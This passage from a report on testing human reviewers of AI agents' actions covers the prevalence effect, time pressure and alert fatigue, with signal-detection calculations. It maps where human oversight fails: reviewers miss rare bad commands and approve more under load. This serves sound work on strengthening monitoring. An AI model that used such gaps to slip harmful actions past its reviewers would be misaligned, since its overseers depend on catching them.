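Cigna rejected this account in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It said that the software simply matched codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without algorithms or AI, and that 94% of the claims were paid automatically. Medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match, it said, and nobody was denied care because the check took place after treatment. Cigna did not say in this reply how long the directors spent on each claim. Courthouse News' *Judge advances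 case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the process to go ahead. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Estimating the base rate

Complaints are a poor guide to how many items are bad. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal these refusals, so the company would never have heard about most mistakes. Reviewers' objections are no better, because they leave out the errors that reviewers missed.

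A more reliable method is to draw a random sample from all items, including any the system approved automatically, and have two experienced people check each one in depth. They should have full access to the project and no time limit, and should not know what the original reviewer decided. After they settle their disagreements, the share of bad items in the sample is the estimate for all items.

When errors are few, this estimate is very uncertain. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Anthropic used for its interruption rates. With p as the share of bad items found, n as the sample size and k as 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

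[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

If a sample of 400 items contains two bad ones, the estimated rate of bad items is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.14% to 1.8%. For a queue of 1,500 items a day, that means between about 2 and 27 bad items a day. Finding ten bad items in a sample of 2,000 narrows the interval to between 0.27% and 0.92%, but if each of the two checkers needs 20 minutes per item, the larger sample takes more than 1,300 hours of work instead of about 270. These intervals are valid only if errors are independent. One agent can make the same mistake fifty times, so the sample should draw on many different sessions.

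The reviewers' workload may contain bad items even if a sample of it has none. If the true rate of bad items is p, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean sample of 400 therefore suggests only that the rate is below about 0.75%. It would take about 300,000 clean items to show in this way that fewer than one in 100,000 is catastrophic, so the test's designers have to assume a rate for very rare and severe actions.

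The checkers' mistakes distort the measured base rate more when bad items are rare. Suppose 0.5% of items are bad, and the checkers find 90% of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the good ones. They will report a base rate of about 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure. They should confirm each fault they find, for example by running the command on a copy of the project.

The same exercise can also estimate the catch rate, but too imprecisely to replace a separate test. Suppose the team's reviewers approve 29,100 items in four weeks and reject 900. The checkers find that 15 of 100 rejected items were really bad, which implies about 135 catches. They also find one bad item among 400 approved ones, which implies about 73 misses and a catch rate of 65%. But the confidence interval around one in 400 runs from 13 misses to 408, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 25% to 91%.

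### The load profile

The results should fit on one page for the test's designers to work from. The example below is for the invented team of five, recorded over 20 working days. Each column describes one actual day, because combining the worst value of every measure would produce a day that never happened. Four weeks may not include the worst day of the year, so the designers should also check older volume records.

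In this example, the approval rate rises from 97% to 99% as the queue grows. Unless busy days bring fewer bad items, the reviewers are either approving more of them or raising fewer false alarms. Testing the reviewers only at the typical load would not show which.

| | Typical day (median) | Busy day (third busiest) | Peak day (busiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the queue | 1,500 | 1,950 | 2,700 |
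| Reviewers present | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Items per reviewer | 300 | 390 | 675 |
| Usable minutes, whole team | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,440 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Minutes spent on objections | 450 | 390 | 270 |
| Time left per item | 54 seconds | 43 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Items per reviewer in the busiest hour | 75 | 110 | 180 |
| Most items waiting at once | 120 | 310 | 900 |
| Longest stretch without a break | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
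| Interruptions per hour | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Base rate (one estimate for all 20 days) | 0.5% (0.14% to 1.8%) | Same | Same |
| What the reviewer sees | One-line command, with project files one click away | Same | Same |
| Quota | 300 items per reviewer | Same | Same |
| Cost of objecting | Ten minutes and a written reason | Same | Same |

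## Setting how rare errors are in the test

In the load profile above, about one item in 200 is bad, while tests of reviewers often use a rate closer to one in two. The difference matters because people tend to miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from people looking at pictures, so it applies less directly to text and code.

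### Rare targets in luggage and blood samples

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers with no special training to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, built to resemble X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe later explained that the team did not use experts because a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but could not read that many in an afternoon. A test with a 1% base rate needs thousands of pictures, since even 2,000 contain only 20 tools.

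Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with small changes. Ten people missed 10% of tools when the base rate was 50%, 19% when it was 10% and 31% when it was 2%. This happened even though the researchers had warned them that tools would usually be rare and that they should resist answering "no" automatically. Wolfe reports similar results for newly trained airport screeners and for specialists who examine cervical cells, so training does not remove the effect either.

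Adding reviewers may not help, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells, knowing what share were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting improves accuracy only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

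An overall base rate can also hide much rarer kinds of error. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about finding illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, if 0.5% of an agent's actions are bad and one in twenty of those exposes a password, a reviewer sees an exposed password once in 4,000 actions. A test in which half of the errors were exposed passwords would make that fault familiar to reviewers, whatever the test's overall base rate.

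### How rarity produces misses

A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred items may stop checking the next one before reaching its fault. The reviewer then spends less time on good items, and d′ falls because they have examined less of each item. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer.

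People can spend less time searching simply because they expect to find less. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies in which experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. Researchers told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. The radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

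Haste does not fully explain why people miss rare targets. When Wolfe's team penalised people for answering too quickly, they slowed down but still missed many. *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes the summary of a later experiment in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, but people did not give their very frequent "yes" answers any faster. This suggests that the base rate also shifts the criterion. When targets are rare, this shift raises misses and lowers false alarms, while d′ stays roughly the same. The original tool searches showed this trade-off. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a later study of skin lesions, describes the prevalence effect as largely, but not entirely, a shift in the criterion.

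Fleck and Mitroff proposed that another cause is pressing "no" out of habit before noticing the target. They gave ten other participants a key for reversing their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools as the tools became rarer, much like the group without the key. After corrections, the figures were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all corrections (94.4%) were to misses. Participants without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool, though nobody had told them about the mistake, which suggests that some had noticed it.

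That result has not held up well. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that other researchers who offered a correction key still found the prevalence effect, and that one of the original pair later published evidence of it too. Such slips probably do happen when people answer every two or three seconds, as they did here, and they could also happen to someone clicking through an agent's permission prompts. If the real job lets reviewers withdraw an approval, the test should too, and the log should record how often and how soon they do so.

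### What a change of criterion costs

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, becomes more reluctant to object, and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.5% while d′ stays at 2.93. The catch rate then falls to about 64%, because z(0.5%) is −2.58 and the z value of the new catch rate is 2.93 − 2.58 = 0.35.

The table applies this to 10,000 items, of which 50 are bad. Its last row shows the criterion at which this reviewer makes the fewest total mistakes.

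| | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Criterion (c) | Bad items missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 5% | 90% | 0.18 | 5 | about 498 | 95.0% |
| More reluctant | 0.5% | 64% | 1.11 | 18 | about 50 | 99.3% |
| Fewest mistakes | 0.05% | 36% | 1.81 | 32 | 5 | 99.6% |

So a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should let nearly two-thirds of the bad items through. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any base rate and any pair of costs:

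c = (1/d′) × ln[(good items ÷ bad items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

At a base rate of 0.5%, there are 199 good items for every bad one. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the best c is ln(199) ÷ 2.93, or 1.81, where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of the items are bad, the best c is zero, which gives a catch rate of about 93%. At the 0.5% base rate, the reluctant reviewer's criterion is best if a miss is about eight times as harmful as a false alarm, and the original criterion is best if a miss is about 117 times as harmful.

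Reviewers therefore have good reason to move their criterion when errors are rare and most of their objections turn out to be mistaken. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* recounts a suggestion by the researcher Harold Kundel that readers in this position unconsciously cut their false positives and lose some true positives as well. But reviewers are weighing the consequences for themselves. In the invented team, every objection requires ten minutes and a written reason from the reviewer, while somebody else bears the loss of a deleted database. A company that installs a human check against rare disasters needs a criterion that reflects how much harm the disaster would do.

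Similar reasoning applies to how long a reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to spend the fewest minutes in total, counting the time that any missed fault will cost later. The best checking time t is:

t = T × ln(p ÷ p₀), with p₀ = T ÷ (D − R)

T is the average time needed to find a fault that is there, p is the share of drafts with a fault, R is the time needed to repair a fault and D is the time lost if it escapes. In Lijo's example, T is 5 minutes, R is 10 and D is 600, which makes p₀, the base rate below which the worker should not check at all, about 0.85%. If half of the drafts are faulty, the worker should check each one for about 20 minutes and will catch 98% of the faults. If 5% are faulty, the check should take 9 minutes and will catch 83%, and if 1% are, it should take less than a minute and will catch 15%. But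 if an escaped fault lost 1,000 hours instead of ten, the worker should spend about 20 minutes on each draft even at a base rate of 0.5%.

The 64% figure assumes that the curves for good and bad items are equally wide. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites studies that varied the base rate and favoured a measure that assumes the curve for bad items is about 1.7 times as wide. On that assumption, the catch rate would fall from 90% to about 76% rather than 64%. But the ordinary d′ formula would then give 3.30 instead of 2.93, so a tester would record an improvement in ability that had not happened. The same error could hide a real loss of ability.

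### Studies that found no effect

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, showed ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 lung scans each. Of the scans, 40% contained harmless air pockets, 8% contained a type of nodule that can be early cancer, and 2% contained clear cancers. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the air pockets but only 1.7% of the nodules and 1.5% of the cancers, the reverse of the usual pattern, in which people miss rarer targets more often. The novices missed 6.7%, 8.7% and 11.5%, but the differences between these rates were not statistically significant.

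The researchers suggest that knowing which lesions are serious, or having to look for several kinds at once, can counteract the effect of rarity. The first idea fits the radiologists' results and would be encouraging for reviewers who know which actions are catastrophic. But half the scans contained something to report, so "nothing here" never became the routine answer. The researchers also made the task easy on purpose, and the radiologists' d′ was above 4. The novices did miss more as lesions became rarer, so ten people may have been too few to confirm an effect. An earlier experiment by Wolfe's team had a similar mix of common and rare targets, and half of its pictures were also empty. Its participants missed the rare targets more often, though nobody tested that difference statistically.

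The other well-known null result is a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues. The research plan on the grants database Grantome was to compare base rates from about 33% down to about 2%. Fleck and Mitroff report that the study found no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. They note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, whereas their own participants gave 1,400 answers at under three seconds each. Radiologists may work too slowly to make hasty errors. But speed cannot be the full explanation, because Evans and colleagues later found more misses among radiologists doing their ordinary clinical work.

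A study that measures only how well readers separate healthy cases from diseased ones can miss a large change in their criterion for calling a case diseased. In the chest X-ray research on expectations, readers who expected more disease looked for longer but were no more accurate, according to an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*.

Feedback may also explain part of the disagreement. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted their criterion to the base rate only when they were told whether their answers were right. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received no such feedback, but they read on the screen before each set of pictures whether targets would be common or rare. People may adjust to the base rate only if they have some way of knowing it. A short test without feedback or warning could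 therefore use a realistic base rate and still miss an effect that develops over months at work.

### From pictures to text and code

Experiments that vary the base rate are much less common for written material. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of people sorting fraudulent emails from genuine ones, made half of the emails fraudulent. The researchers acknowledge that the share in real inboxes is far smaller, and explain that a realistic rate would have required showing participants many more emails.

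Lijo tested the checking model on text, but with an AI reviewer, which checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though it tended to check either everything or nothing. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This shows that expecting errors to be rare can cut short the checking of text as well as images. The result isn't evidence about people, as Lijo acknowledges, and the reviewer had explicit costs to weigh.

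The likely cause of human reviewers' misses depends on the job. A permission prompt is a line or two long, so misses seem more likely to come from habit or a reluctance to flag problems than from ending the search too soon. A whole program takes much longer to examine, which gives a reviewer many more chances to stop early. Code reviewers can also run tests, which stay just as thorough when faults are rare, provided the reviewer keeps running them. These are inferences from the picture studies, and only a trial on the actual items can confirm them.

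Text and agent logs also contain more borderline cases than luggage does, and people can become stricter about these when clear errors are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous command might likewise start objecting to merely untidy ones. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback determines if people miss rare targets or start counting more things as targets. A test should therefore include clear faults, borderline items and harmless ones, with separate results for each, because more objections to borderline items could hide a fall in the catch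 rate for serious faults.

### Choosing between a realistic and an enriched mix

A test with a realistic base rate produces few bad items to learn from. Adding more bad items solves that problem but usually makes reviewers look better than they are, even when the increase is moderate. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo identification, used false matches in 20% of cases and predicts that people would make errors more often at a real checkpoint, where perhaps fewer than 1% of documents are fake.

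Observing the team at the real error rate avoids the problem but takes a long time. The invented team handles 1,500 items a day, of which seven or eight are bad, but nobody knows which ones, so the tester has to plant errors to measure the catch rate. Planting as many errors as occur naturally would yield 50 in about seven working days, but it would also double the base rate to 1%. Planting a tenth as many would barely change the base rate but would take about 13 weeks. This method relies on the agent and the team not changing much in the meantime, and on planted errors resembling natural ones. Keeping the number of planted errors low also matters because added targets can raise detection, which is the purpose of the technique studied in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

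Testing at several base rates and fitting a trend is quicker. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, and the older experiments fit that pattern reasonably well. In the 2005 study, the catch rate fell from 93% to 84% as the base rate fell from 50% to 10%. Extending a straight line through those two points on a logarithmic scale gives 71% at a 1% base rate, and the actual catch rate was 70%. The same calculation for Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key gives 72% at 2%, and the actual rate was 69%.

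A line through all three points of the 2005 study would give a catch rate of about 66% at a base rate of 0.5%. Across the team's range of uncertainty about its base rate, from 0.14% to 1.8%, the predicted catch rate runs from 59% to 74%. The study tested volunteers looking for tools, so a team would have to fit a line to its own reviewers' results. The method assumes that the trend continues below the lowest rate tested. If reviewers stop checking below some threshold, as in Lijo's model, the line will greatly overestimate the catch rate, so at least one of the tested rates should be close to the real base rate.

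Reviewers also need time to adjust to each error rate. Peltier and Becker gave participants 50 practice trials at the new rate before taking measurements, and the skin-lesion study found that the effects of one set of images persisted into the next. Different reviewers should therefore see the rates in different orders. Practice items can also affect later judgments if reviewers learn the answers. Epping and colleagues ran a trial with 290 people on a labelling platform, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. People also saw a separate stream of images with feedback. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in that stream from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images they were labelling but raised more false alarms.

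The easiest option is to test at an enriched rate and correct the result. False alarms at work are fairly easy to measure because good items are plentiful. The invented team's four-week record implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%. If its reviewers had a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% in an enriched test, their d′ of 2.93 would predict a catch rate of about 84% at work, or 86% with the wider curve for bad items. This corrects for a change in the criterion but assumes that ability stays the same. If reviewers also stop looking sooner when errors are rare, their true catch rate will be lower, so the corrected rate is better treated as an upper limit.

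The correction is less reliable for individuals. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students the same search task at base rates of 50% and 10%. Scores at the two rates correlated at 0.67, so scores at 50% accounted for less than half of the variation in scores at 10%. The drop in base rate from the test to the real job may also be much larger.

A report of an enriched result should state the mix, the correction and what the reviewers knew. Readers in a 2026 ultrasound study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, knew that about half of the cases were malignant, because the researchers did not want to distort their thresholds by hiding the enrichment. This openness makes the test conditions clear, but it also encourages reviewers to adopt a criterion suited to the test. Telling them to expect the real base rate while showing them far more errors would bring their expectations closer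 to those they have at work, but only until they noticed how many errors they were finding.

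## Setting the pace: time limits and backlogs

Whatever the base rate of bad items, a faster pace gives reviewers less time to recognise each one. People who answer faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Researchers have found it in animals from insects to primates (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*). Several teams have tested how time pressure affects people who receive AI advice. The other evidence in this section comes from patent offices, radiology and hospital software.

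Speed trades off against accuracy because it takes time to gather the information needed for an accurate answer. Everyone settles somewhere between fast and careful, often without choosing to, so, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out, neither speed nor accuracy alone measures a person's ability. A reviewer who catches 70% of bad items at 30 seconds each may be more able than one who catches 80% at two minutes each.

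A time limit puts people under pressure only if they need longer than it allows, so some models described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compare the time available with the time required. The invented team needs four minutes to check an item properly. According to its load profile, it has 54 seconds per item on a typical day and 26 on its busiest, which is between about a ninth and a quarter of the time it needs.

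### Deadlines, backlogs and quotas

A test can put reviewers under three kinds of time pressure. The first is a time limit on each decision, as in the browser game described earlier, which suits a job such as stopping a suspicious payment before it clears. The second is a visible backlog, such as a hospital's list of unread scans or a shared queue of flagged agent actions, which shows reviewers how many items are waiting but sets no time limit on any single one. The third is a quota, which requires a certain number of decisions by the end of a day or month and lets reviewers divide the time as they like. Developers who approve their own agent's commands may face none of these. They hurry because they want to finish the task, so a test of that job has to give participants a task they want to finish.

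The patent examiners mentioned earlier, who granted more applications when promotions left them less time for each, work to a quota. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual American examiners through these promotions. Each promotion cut the time allowed for an application by 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top grade had about half as long as those at the bottom. Examiners must find grounds to reject an application, so a shortage of time favours approval. The same is likely in any review where objecting takes longer than approving.

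The kind of time pressure matters even when the average time per item is the same. On a typical day, each of the team's reviewers has 300 items and an average of 54 seconds for each. A reviewer who can divide that time freely could spend 20 seconds on each of 270 routine-looking items and still have six minutes for each of the other 30. A 54-second countdown on each item would prevent this. In a test with that countdown, the reviewer would probably catch fewer of the suspicious-looking bad items than at work, and more of the routine-looking ones.

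### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Three papers report one experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*). About half of the AI's estimates were very accurate, while others were much too high or too low. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

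The table gives the average distance from the true percentage, in percentage points. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI, all 280 answers | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| With AI, the 19 answers where wrong advice overturned a correct judgment | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| With AI, the other 261 answers | 11.18 | 11.10 |

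Across both rounds combined, time pressure had no statistically significant effect on the size of the errors (p = 0.19). When people worked alone, it made them less accurate, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test).

The researchers also counted how often wrong AI advice led someone to abandon a correct answer. They treated an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. This happened in 38 of 560 answers, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The countdown did not make such cases more common, but the resulting answers were further from the truth under time pressure.

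These findings are compatible because overturned judgments made up only 7% of the answers given with AI help. The average error in the other answers hardly changed (last row), so the small overall rise came entirely from the 19 overturned judgments.

Nineteen cases in each condition are too few for a firm conclusion. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 21 points for the 8.4-point difference, so chance could easily explain it. The finding on frequency is just as uncertain, since the data would also fit a true rise or fall of about four percentage points, which is a large change in a rate of 7%.

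*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same answers, found a clearer effect. An AI estimate that was ten points higher was associated with a final answer about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. With the countdown, the weight people gave to their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A third analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), found that hurried participants' use of the advice depended less on whether it was close to their own first opinion. The AI's advice improved accuracy on average, so relying on it more was not always a mistake. But this reliance does harm when the AI is wrong, and a reviewer's job is to catch those cases.

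### Advice before or after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used logic puzzles in which participants applied a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

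In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with two, one for the session and one that suggested 60 seconds for each puzzle. After 60 seconds, the puzzle timer turned red and kept counting, but people could still answer. The table leaves out a further group that saw a mixture of formats. Poor advice means a wrong or second-best recommendation.

| | Accuracy, no clock → clock (second-best answers count half) | Seconds per puzzle | Share of poor advice followed |
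|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

People who saw the advice first were about as accurate under time pressure as without it, but they followed far more of the poor advice (p = 0.008). They may also have accepted more of the good advice, which would have offset some of the harm. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the problem, even though 40% of the recommendations were poor.

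Without a time limit, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. With a time limit, people who saw the advice first followed significantly more of the poor recommendations than those who answered first. Reviewers of an agent's commands normally see the proposal first, so the advice-first row is closer to their job.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which stage of the review is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice and then had time to revise their answers. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and cutting the time for revision usually made them rely on the AI less. A test should therefore limit time at the same stage where reviewers are short of it at work.

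In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. After working against the clock, they stayed fast without it. Practice may explain part of this, but the result makes it harder to compare paces. Reviewers should therefore do the unhurried condition first, or each condition should have different reviewers. A team that has rushed for months may also keep rushing in an unhurried test, which would then underestimate what it could do with enough time.

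### Faster reading and more alerts

In a small pilot study in 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested how reading speed affects radiologists' errors. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others, of similar complexity, twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans at normal speed to 16 in 60 at the faster speed (P = 0.032), although one radiologist missed fewer when reading faster. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase is 3 to 30 percentage points. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study in several hospitals, with cases closer to radiologists' usual workload.

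Some of the extra misses may occur because radiologists under time pressure become more reluctant to report what they see. In an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds, and their false positives fell under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their original time but said they could not have kept up that pace, so a short test at peak pace may overstate what reviewers can do for a whole day.

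*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,191 bowel scans that seven radiologists read in their real work. Those who read more slowly than their colleagues found more polyps (growths that can become cancerous), and each 16% increase in reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. When slower readers reported a polyp, they were right about as often as faster readers. With only seven radiologists, the link could reflect differences between people, since a careful radiologist may be both slower and better, and would not necessarily do worse if hurried. Only an experiment that changes the pace for the same reviewers can separate the effect of pace from these differences.

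A study of medical software suggests that the number of warnings at each decision can matter more than the total amount of work. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to automatic reminders, such as one to offer a vaccine. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting a reminder. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. Acceptance also fell when the same reminder was repeated for the same patient, but the number of patients or visits a year made no detectable difference.

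Pace may still be harmful. Annual totals measure it poorly, because a full-time clinician sees more patients a year than a part-time one even if both spend equally long on each. Acceptance rates also differ from catch rates, since a clinician may be right to dismiss a reminder, especially a repeated one. But the result suggests that a test should copy the number of prompts in each task and the share that are repeats, as well as the daily total.

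The timing of a prompt can also affect how people treat it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. An agent's permission prompt can interrupt a developer in the same way.

### Plotting catch rate against time per item

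A team has to test its reviewers at several paces to find out how fast they can work before their accuracy suffers. *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* describes the general method, in which researchers make people respond over a wide range of times and measure accuracy at each. An untimed test cannot show how accuracy changes with response time, because people with no time limit tend to answer once they feel confident, which leaves few quick answers to study.

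Theory cannot supply it either. In the simplest model, every second of reading adds the same amount of independent evidence, and d′ grows with the square root of time:

d′ at time t = d′ at time T × √(t ÷ T)

A reviewer with a d′ of 2.93 at four minutes would then have a d′ of 1.39 at 54 seconds. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the catch rate would fall from 90% to about 40%. But if most faults are visible in the first line of a command, the catch rate might barely fall. If finding a fault means opening a file, the catch rate could drop sharply once the time limit is too short to open it.

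The invented team should test at its typical, busy and peak paces, and once without time pressure. Reviewers work to a quota, so the test should give them their usual number of items and let them divide the time themselves, with no countdown. Items should arrive in the pattern recorded on a real day, because the peak-day average is 26 seconds per item, but in one hour each reviewer receives 180 items, which leaves at most 20 seconds for each. Every objection should take ten minutes, as it does at work, or reviewers will have more reading time in the test than on the job.

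Suppose the test gave these results. The daily figures assume a base rate of 0.5%.

| Pace | Time per item | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Bad items caught per day | Bad items missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 4 minutes | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 | – | – |
| Typical | 54 seconds | 80% | 2.6% | 2.78 | 0.55 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Busy | 43 seconds | 74% | 1.6% | 2.79 | 0.75 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
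| Peak | 26 seconds | 45% | 0.8% | 2.28 | 1.27 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

Between the typical and busy paces, reviewers tell good items from bad equally well but become less willing to object. Between the busy and peak paces, they also get worse at telling the two apart, and the catch rate drops sharply. The team should add a test at about 35 seconds per item to find where the drop begins. If reviewers always spent at least 43 seconds per item, the four present on the peak day could handle fewer than 1,600 of the 2,700 items.

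The team would not notice this drop from its own records. Naito points out that reviewers miss V × p × (1 − d) errors, where p is the probability of an error and d is the share detected, while an organisation sees and reacts only to the V × p × d errors they catch. Here reviewers catch about six bad items on both a typical day and the peak day, but they miss five times as many on the peak day.

The curve should use the pace the team set, not the time a reviewer spent on each bad item. People spend longer on hard items, so sorting individual decisions by time spent can make longer reviews seem less accurate. To check that reviewers did speed up, the team can borrow a method from Obaro and colleagues, who timed only the scans that radiologists passed as normal, because measuring and describing a polyp takes extra time. They also discarded times under 5 minutes or over 60 minutes as likely signs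 of an earlier reading or an interruption.

A team that changes its review interface needs to measure a new curve of catch rate against review time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Such a display might still raise the catch rate for reviewers who have only 26 seconds, but a team would have to test it at that pace to find out.

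### Signs of an artificial time limit

- Each item has a countdown, although the real pressure comes from a queue or a quota. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiment, since pathologists' deadlines depend on how many specimens are waiting.
- The limit comes from something other than the workload. Rosbach and colleagues first estimated that entering an answer took at least seven seconds. When pilot testers found that too short, they chose ten, the average time of the fastest tester.
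- Running out of time has different consequences from those at work. The pathologists' image blurred after three-quarters of the countdown, but they could still submit a late answer. At work, an unfinished item might wait until the next day or go through unchecked.
- Reviewers cannot put a hard item aside and return to it, or save time on easy items to spend on hard ones, although they do both at work.
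- Decision times look unlike those in the work log. If many decisions fall in the last second before the limit, the countdown is setting the pace. If nearly everyone finishes early, the test has a time limit but no time pressure.

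## Setting the length of the session: fatigue and habituation

A reviewer who can sustain a given pace for ten minutes may not sustain it for three hours, and may check less carefully after six months in the job. Detection can fall within a single monitoring session, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Tiredness can build up over a long shift or several consecutive shifts. Over weeks, reviewers can also get used to finding nothing wrong and stop looking closely, which is habituation. Each decline needs its own test, because a break may restore attention without changing a habit, and even a long session cannot reveal a change that takes months. The evidence on habituation comes from people reviewing AI agents' code, and most of the rest comes from laboratory experiments, radiology and baggage screening.

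### Mackworth's clock

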